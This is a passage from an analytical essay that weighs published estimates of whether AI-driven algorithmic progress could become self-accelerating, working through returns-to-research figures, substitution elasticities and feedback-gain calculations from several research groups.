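| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Computing time for equal strength | Tests run | 2013–2024 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
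| Same, vision | Training compute | Authors | 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Same, reinforcement learning | Experience needed | Authors | 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Same, SAT solvers | Running time | Authors | 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Same, linear programming | Running time | Authors | 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language | Training compute | Papers | — | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
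| Ho and Whitfill, vision | Training compute | Papers | — | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Training compute | Staff and compute | 2022–2025 | 0.96, or 0.32 with fixed compute |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several efficiencies | Researchers | Mixed | 1–4 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Equivalent number of AI copies | Researchers | 2012–2022, adjusted to 2030 | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) |
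| Tadepalli | Average of four efficiencies | Company staff | 2012–2025 for output, mostly since 2022 for input | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) |

The rows are also not fully independent, because Erdil and colleagues' estimate, Davidson and Houlden's starting point and Tadepalli's average all use the same nine-month doubling time for vision. An error in that measurement would push these estimates in the same direction, so the clustering of r near 1 is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Epoch AI puts more weight on Stockfish than on the other four fields because its data are much better, though chess is further from the research that AI labs do.

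### Estimating substitution from what labs buy

Whitfill and Wu avoided measuring research output by estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from what AI labs buy.

If a lab buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research effort it wants, and σ is constant, that mix satisfies:

K/H = (γ/(1−γ) × w/p)^σ

K is research compute, H is the number of researchers, w is the wage, p is the price of compute, and γ sets how important compute is relative to labour. The amount of research does not appear, because the formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles effort, so the best mix is the same for a small programme and a large one. Taking logarithms gives an equation that an analyst can fit to data:

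ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

If wages rise fourfold relative to the price of compute and the lab responds by using 16 times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted a separate constant for each lab. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs increased their compute per researcher by an even larger factor. They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

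The result changes completely if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The number of such experiments that a lab can afford is its research compute divided by T, the compute used to train its frontier models. An experiment of this kind costs p × T. If the price of compute halves while frontier training runs grow tenfold, each experiment becomes five times as expensive even though chips are cheaper. The equation becomes:

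ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labs need researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions.

Neither version uses a measure of research output, so a better measure of A would not settle which is right. That depends on how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the size that suffices doesn't grow with the frontier, raw compute is a reasonable unit. If they have to test ideas near the frontier, the number of large experiments is a better unit. Evidence that some of the most important algorithms help more at larger scales favours the second version, but doesn't show that every useful experiment has to be large.

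The data on research compute are too weak to decide the matter. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every lab in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption and puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. Once the regression accounts for training compute, only differences in headcount are left to determine σ. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

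The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper describes its robustness checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but this estimate is below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements, and is too imprecise to exclude 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49 for the first version and −0.77 for the second.

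The direction of causation is another concern. If researchers become better at using compute, labs may both pay them more and give each of them more compute, even if neither input can easily replace the other. To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu used variation in local wages for skilled workers, which should affect what a lab pays but not how its research works. The resulting estimates were similar, at 2.77 and 0.13.

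The method still requires several assumptions that wages can't test:

- Labs must be free to buy the cheapest mix at market prices. A lab that couldn't get enough chips during a shortage would have less compute per researcher than the equation predicts.
- The relative importance of compute, γ, must stay constant. If deep learning made compute more useful while its price was falling, labs would have bought more of it anyway, and the regression would credit the price and overestimate σ.
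- The share of staff who do research must stay constant, because the headcounts include people who work on products and operations.
- AI systems must have done little of the research. Whitfill and Wu consider this safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, but dropping 2024 barely changed their estimates.

This method still depends partly on output, because the labs chose their inputs with some output in mind. If they hired researchers and bought compute to make products cheaper or safer as well as to improve algorithms, σ describes that whole mix of goals and may differ from the σ for algorithmic efficiency alone.

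The estimate of σ also affects how to read the values of r. Ho and Whitfill assume that σ is exactly 1 when they reduce the figure to compare with the threshold from 0.96 to 0.32. If σ is above 1, AI researchers can eventually make up for the lack of extra compute, and the figure is again 0.96. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling as the number of AI researchers grows, and the figure is zero, whichever efficiency the analyst chose as the output.

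## Does research output compound in the unit in which it is measured?

An r of 1.2 implies accelerating progress only if another doubling of the measured output increases research effort enough in the next round. The usual test of whether r is above 1 assumes that doubling the output also doubles research effort. This assumption is close to true by definition for one kind of efficiency, but it is a guess for most of the others.

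### Where the assumption enters

The assumption enters when AI systems do all the research and A is the work they produce per unit of compute. With K for the compute that runs them, Epoch AI writes research effort as:

R = K · A

With K fixed, this makes 1 the threshold for r. The equation suits inference efficiency, which is the amount of work a finished model does per unit of compute. Suppose a lab's cluster runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If engineers halve the computation needed to run the same model, efficiency doubles and the cluster can run 20,000 copies.

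Doubling training efficiency halves the compute needed for the lab's next training run, but the finished model may take as much compute to run as before, in which case the cluster would still run 10,000 copies. Sample efficiency is even less directly related to the number of copies, since a system that learns a game from half as many attempts may need no less compute to train or to run.

This is why Epoch AI warns about the line at r = 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The series for SAT solvers and linear programming do measure running time, but those programs do no research, so improving them doesn't help their developers find further improvements. Their r describes only how hard improvements were to find.

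Epoch AI adds that thinking is the model's only input to research. If researchers also need experiments, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources those experiments require, then doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles research effort.

### When effort grows faster or slower than output

The test is easy to generalise. Suppose effort grows as A^c, so that doubling the measured output multiplies effort by 2^c. (Earlier, c was the power to which an analyst raised the output. Here it is the elasticity of research effort with respect to the output.) The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(cλ−β), and progress accelerates if:

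c · r > 1

The table shows how much c matters. In every row r is 1, with λ and β both 0.5, and the first doubling of A takes 12 months (the values are illustrative):

| c | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% longer | 24 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months |
| 1.1 | 3% shorter | 10.4 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months |

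The exponent also adjusts for changes of unit. In the earlier example, the inverse of reducible loss had an r of 0.05. Its c is 20, so c·r is 1, the same as for efficiency.

### What a gain in training efficiency is worth

A lab can turn better training methods into research effort by training an equally capable model that needs less compute to run. Davidson and Houlden, in an appendix to their work for Forethought, estimate from the Chinchilla scaling results that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. The reduction is twofold if the lab cuts model size and training text by the same factor. Training compute is proportional to their product, so a quarter of the compute means half the parameters and half the text, and a model with half the parameters needs about half the compute per token. The reduction is fourfold if the lab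 shrinks only the model.

These figures correspond to a c between 0.5 and 1. Multiplying them by the starting r of 1.4 for computer vision gives a c·r of 0.7 to 1.4, and Davidson and Houlden settle on about 1. They then raise this to between 1 and 2 because labs can also cut running costs after training, for example by removing parameters from a finished model, storing its numbers less precisely, or sending easy tasks to a smaller model.

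The lab could instead use the gain to get a smarter model. Davidson and Houlden's guess at the conversion factor makes c equal to 2 in that case. A lab would choose whichever use produces more research, so the higher value is the relevant one if their guess is right. The efficiency-only calculation is still useful because it doesn't require an estimate of how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

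Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a lower figure of about 1.1 by breaking the gain into parts. Greenblatt guessed that improvements which double training efficiency would, if aimed at running costs, cut them by a factor of 2^1.25, or 2.4. Smaller models also think faster, with speed rising as roughly the cube root of the cost reduction. Greenblatt weighted cost by 0.7 and speed by 0.3, because extra parallel workers add less than their number suggests. The exponents then add up to exactly 1:

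1.25 × 0.7 + (1.25/3) × 0.3 = 1.0

Greenblatt called this a coincidence and added 0.1 for improvements aimed directly at speed or at the quality of each token. The 1.25 is the least certain number. Greenblatt considered anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible, and that range alone would put c between 0.4 and 1.6 before the extra 0.1. After an exchange with Davidson, Greenblatt moved towards 2.

An analyst can't directly multiply Greenblatt's c of 1.1 by an r based on headcount. Greenblatt measures labour by how much faster a fixed team would have to work, so doubling the number of people counts as only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as much labour. In units of headcount, the same c would be 1.1/0.7, or about 1.6. The product c·r is the same in either unit if both factors use the same unit.

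In another estimate that Davidson and Houlden cite, Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give a lab 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If thinking four times as fast counts as having four times as many copies, number and speed together give a factor of 4,000. The improvement in quality would have to be worth another factor of 250 for c to be 1, and 250 million for c to be 2. A c of 2 is possible, since any number of mediocre researchers might fail to solve some research problems, but it is a very strong claim to extrapolate from experiments on small models.

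Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out that effort is proportional to training efficiency only if the effective number of AI researchers rises linearly with training compute. They also note that most models of an intelligence explosion count copies, while most people imagine AI getting smarter. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little. An analyst could instead use intelligence as the output. Intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r, but each unit of it might add more to research, which would raise c.

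Suppose efficiency has an r of 1.2, and intelligence doubles once for every four doublings of efficiency. With intelligence as the output, r is 0.3, so c has to exceed 3.3 for progress to accelerate, which means a doubling of intelligence would have to be worth more than about ten times as many researchers. Nobody has good evidence on whether it is, and there is no agreed way to tell when intelligence has doubled.

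The need for experiments lowers c further. If labour accounts for a third of research effort under the Cobb–Douglas formula and experimental compute is fixed, a c of 2 falls to 0.67, and progress then accelerates only if r is above 1.5.

Gains in training efficiency also take time to reach the next round of research, because the lab has to train a new model first. In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, which uses up some of the gains. If the pace of progress would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it doubles after six instead. This hardly changes their forecasts. The probability of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without.

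### Splitting the loop into three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a single c by putting AI capability between efficiency and effort. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The feedback gain is the product of the elasticities around this loop:

feedback gain = (returns to research) × (elasticity of effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency)

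The returns to research are r, and the product of the other two factors is c. To see why the threshold is 1, suppose a lab permanently raises research effort by 1%. Efficiency eventually becomes r% higher than it would have been. This makes models more capable, which adds to research effort again. If this adds more than the original 1%, each round of the loop increases effort by more than the last.

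The gain doesn't depend on how the analyst scales capability. Suppose one analyst measures capability as C and another as C². A 1% improvement in algorithms raises C² by twice the percentage that it raises C, so the elasticity of capability to efficiency doubles. But a 1% increase in C² represents half as much improvement as a 1% increase in C, so the elasticity of effort to capability halves. The gain is the product of these two elasticities, so it stays the same.

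The units of efficiency and effort also cancel in the feedback gain, because each quantity is the output of one step and the input of the next. For example, if the analyst records the square root of efficiency, r halves and the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency doubles, so their product is unchanged. The feedback gain therefore has a threshold of 1 in any unit, while the threshold for r alone depends on the unit.

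The cancellation works only if the analyst uses the same capability measure in both steps. An analyst could easily take the effect of efficiency on capability from Epoch AI's index and the effect of capability on research from a company's internal index. If a point on the company's index represented twice as much progress as a point on Epoch's, the calculated gain would be twice the true one.

### Is one point of capability worth 15% more research?

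In the formula, Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that measure, the elasticity of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) to the index.

The gain reaches 1 if each point of the index raises the logarithm of research effort by 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

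The estimate of the actual effect uses the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. There was no conclusive evidence of any benefit when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so that model serves as the baseline. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. The logarithm of effort therefore rises by ln 4 / 16, or 0.087, per point, and the feedback gain is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

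The right-hand column repeats the calculation on an index that divides every ECI point into ten:

| | Published ECI | ECI with each point divided into ten |
|---|---|---|
| Points per unit of ln A | 6.5 | 65 |
| Effort needed per point (in logs) | 0.154 | 0.0154 |
| Points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 160 |
| Effort gained per point (in logs) | 0.087 | 0.0087 |
| Feedback gain | 0.56 | 0.56 |

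Progress falls short of each threshold by the same proportion, although the thresholds look very different. Over 16 published points, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold, rather than fourfold, to reach the threshold.

This keeps the result from depending on an arbitrary unit, but bad data can still make it wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think 4× is very likely too high. Research effort also depends on compute, so a productivity gain for engineers does not raise research effort by the same factor. If labour is a third of effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by a factor of 1.6, and the feedback gain is 0.19.

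Other errors could put the feedback gain above 1. The calculation spreads the fourfold increase in effort evenly over 16 points, but AI may have been of little use to researchers until recently. If the whole increase came in the last eight points, each of those points added 0.17 to the logarithm of effort, and the recent feedback gain is 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the elasticity is probably rising. And if efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r is 2.1 and the feedback gain is 1.18 even with the increase spread over all 16 points. The estimate of 0.56 is therefore weak evidence that progress isn't already self-sustaining.

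The 6.5 is also uncertain because it is the slope of the index against training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal proportional increase in compute would. That assumption fails if the algorithms help more in larger training runs.

### A second estimate from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the effect of capability on effort without a productivity survey. They treat effective AI labour as K·C^γ, where K is the compute that runs AI researchers, C is capability, and γ measures how well quality can replace quantity. If the lab minimises its costs, the elasticity of effort to capability is γ times the share of research spending spent on running AI researchers.

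They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of how developers can trade training compute against inference compute. Multiplying by 6.5 gives 1.0 to 1.95, so if AI researchers were the only input to research, c would be between about 1 and 2, close to the guesses by Greenblatt and by Davidson and Houlden. This agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence, because Tadepalli cites the same study for the finding that one to two orders of magnitude more training compute saves about one order of magnitude of inference compute, which would imply a c of only 0.5 to 1.

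If r is 1 and AI researchers account for a tenth of research spending, the feedback gain would be only 0.1 to 0.2. Their share would have to be between 29% and 58% to match the survey-based figure of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low, which is another reason to doubt the fourfold productivity gain. But the share may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

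### Accelerating efficiency and accelerating capability

A feedback gain above 1 means that efficiency accelerates. Capability also accelerates only if each 1% increase in efficiency keeps raising it by about as much. Cunningham and colleagues think this is roughly true for the exponential of the ECI, because the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude.

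The choice of unit can also affect whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. Suppose efficiency triples one year and quadruples the next, adding 7.1 and then 9.0 points to the index. The exponential of the index grows faster in the second year. But the percentage growth of the index itself depends on its arbitrary zero. If the index starts at 100, its growth rises from 7.1% to 8.4%, but if it starts at 10, its growth falls from 71% to 53%.

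### Improvements that stop feeding back

A large gain in one algorithm can add little to overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute is the sum of what two algorithms use, where AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the compute, making the improvable algorithm ten times as efficient cuts the total from 1 to 0.55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Making it infinitely efficient would raise that factor only to 2. An analyst who measured progress on that algorithm alone would see rapid improvement continue long after it had almost stopped speeding up research.

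There is also a limit to how much some algorithms can improve. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, as they are with this kind of optimisation. A burst of measured progress there could therefore be temporary.

An analyst can also miss feedback by tracking only one kind of efficiency. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate stocks. Higher training efficiency makes models more capable, and higher inference efficiency lets a lab run more of them. Either change helps researchers further improve both kinds of efficiency.

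Suppose that each 1% rise in training or inference efficiency makes the next percentage gain in that same efficiency 1% harder to find. A 1% rise in training efficiency speeds up research on both by 0.6%, and a 1% rise in inference efficiency speeds up research on both by 0.5%. Neither can sustain acceleration by itself, because 0.6 and 0.5 are both below 1. But if both rise by 1%, research speeds up by 1.1% while improvements get only 1% harder to find, so growth accelerates. An analyst who looked only at training efficiency would wrongly predict a slowdown.

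In practice, running more copies may contribute little. Cunningham and colleagues see evidence of this in METR's experiments on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents' returns to spending flattened quickly. If the 0.5 in the example fell to zero, only the 0.6 from training efficiency would remain, and progress would slow.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects to adding up researchers of different quality. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same objection applies to treating many copies of a weak model as equal to a few copies of a strong one.

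In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute does on those tasks. Because the hidden level of technology behind both has no natural unit, Tadepalli compares the growth of capability and the growth of efficiency each with the growth of research effort.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Suppose AI does half of the tasks instantly and for free, and people concentrate on the rest. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output at most doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, output can rise at most 5.9-fold. With 90% of tasks automated, these limits become 10-fold and about 370-fold.

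If only capability improves, total AI labour stays the same. A lab with 1,000 researchers and enough compute to do the work of another 500 can never do more than 1,500 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks it automates.

Progress therefore accelerates in the long run only if both ratios are above 1. The first, for inference efficiency, is the r of 1.07 given earlier. The second is the growth of the limit set by human tasks, divided by the same growth of research effort.

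No public list shows which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the growth of the automated share from time horizons. The natural logarithm of the horizon has grown by 1.93 a year since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth, or 0.89 a year, to software. To estimate how much research work lies in longer tasks, Tadepalli assumes that the distribution of work by task length has a Pareto tail, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. With a fitted tail index of 1.31, that fraction is 60%.

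Multiplying 0.89 by 1.31 gives the rate at which the human share of the work shrinks, about 1.16 a year. Dividing that rate by 1 − 0.61 gives the growth of the limit, about 3.0 a year. Dividing that growth by 0.86, the growth of research effort, gives a ratio of 3.45. The unit of task length cancels here too. If an analyst recorded the square of each length, the horizon would grow twice as fast and the tail index would be half as large, so their product would stay the same.

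The tail index is poorly supported. METR had measured human completion times for 96 suitable tasks, but only 15 took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. We can only guess whether work on tasks that take weeks or months follows the same curve. When Tadepalli includes tasks of one to four hours in the fit, the index falls to 0.52, which would lower the ratio to about 1.4. Fixed proportions between tasks would have a similar effect. With both changes, the ratio would be 0.53, well below the threshold.

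In Tadepalli's simulation, 49% of draws meet both conditions, 37% fail only the efficiency condition, 7% fail only the capability condition, and 7% fail both. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the draws only cover the range of published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is somewhat firmer, since efficiency has the lower ratio in 80% of draws.

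Tadepalli acknowledges several limits besides the quality of the data. The model omits experimental compute, which could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. The share of tasks that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the model isn't suited to fully automated research. And an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as more efficient at choosing experiments. This excludes the kind of explosion, driven by superhuman judgement, that some forecasters expect.

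### Why the approaches give different answers

The models also disagree about whether strength in one part of the loop can make up for weakness in another:

| Model | How better AI adds to research | Condition for acceleration | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | More work per unit of compute | r > 1 | 0.83 for chess |
| Forethought | More copies, or improvements of equal value | c·r > 1 | 1.2 |
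| Cunningham and colleagues | More capable models raise effort | Product of three elasticities > 1 | 0.56 |
| Tadepalli | More work per unit of compute, and more tasks automated | Both ratios > 1 | 1.07 and 3.45 |

Because the feedback gain is a product of elasticities, it can exceed 1 even if each increase in capability adds little to research, as long as capability rises steeply enough with efficiency. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow this, because the slower of the two kinds of progress determines the long-run result. Cunningham and colleagues' approach can still account for a bottleneck, because it doesn't assume that the elasticities are constant. If human tasks became a bottleneck, the elasticity of effort to capability would fall, and so would the feedback gain. But measuring the gain before then wouldn't show that the bottleneck was coming.

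The low estimate of 0.56 and Forethought's 1.2 also describe different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback while people still do much of the research, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has taken over all of it. The spending formula suggests how the first situation could turn into the second. If r were 1, and AI researchers and experimental compute each took half of the research budget, the feedback gain would be between 0.5 and 1. If r were even slightly higher, the upper end of that range would pass 1.
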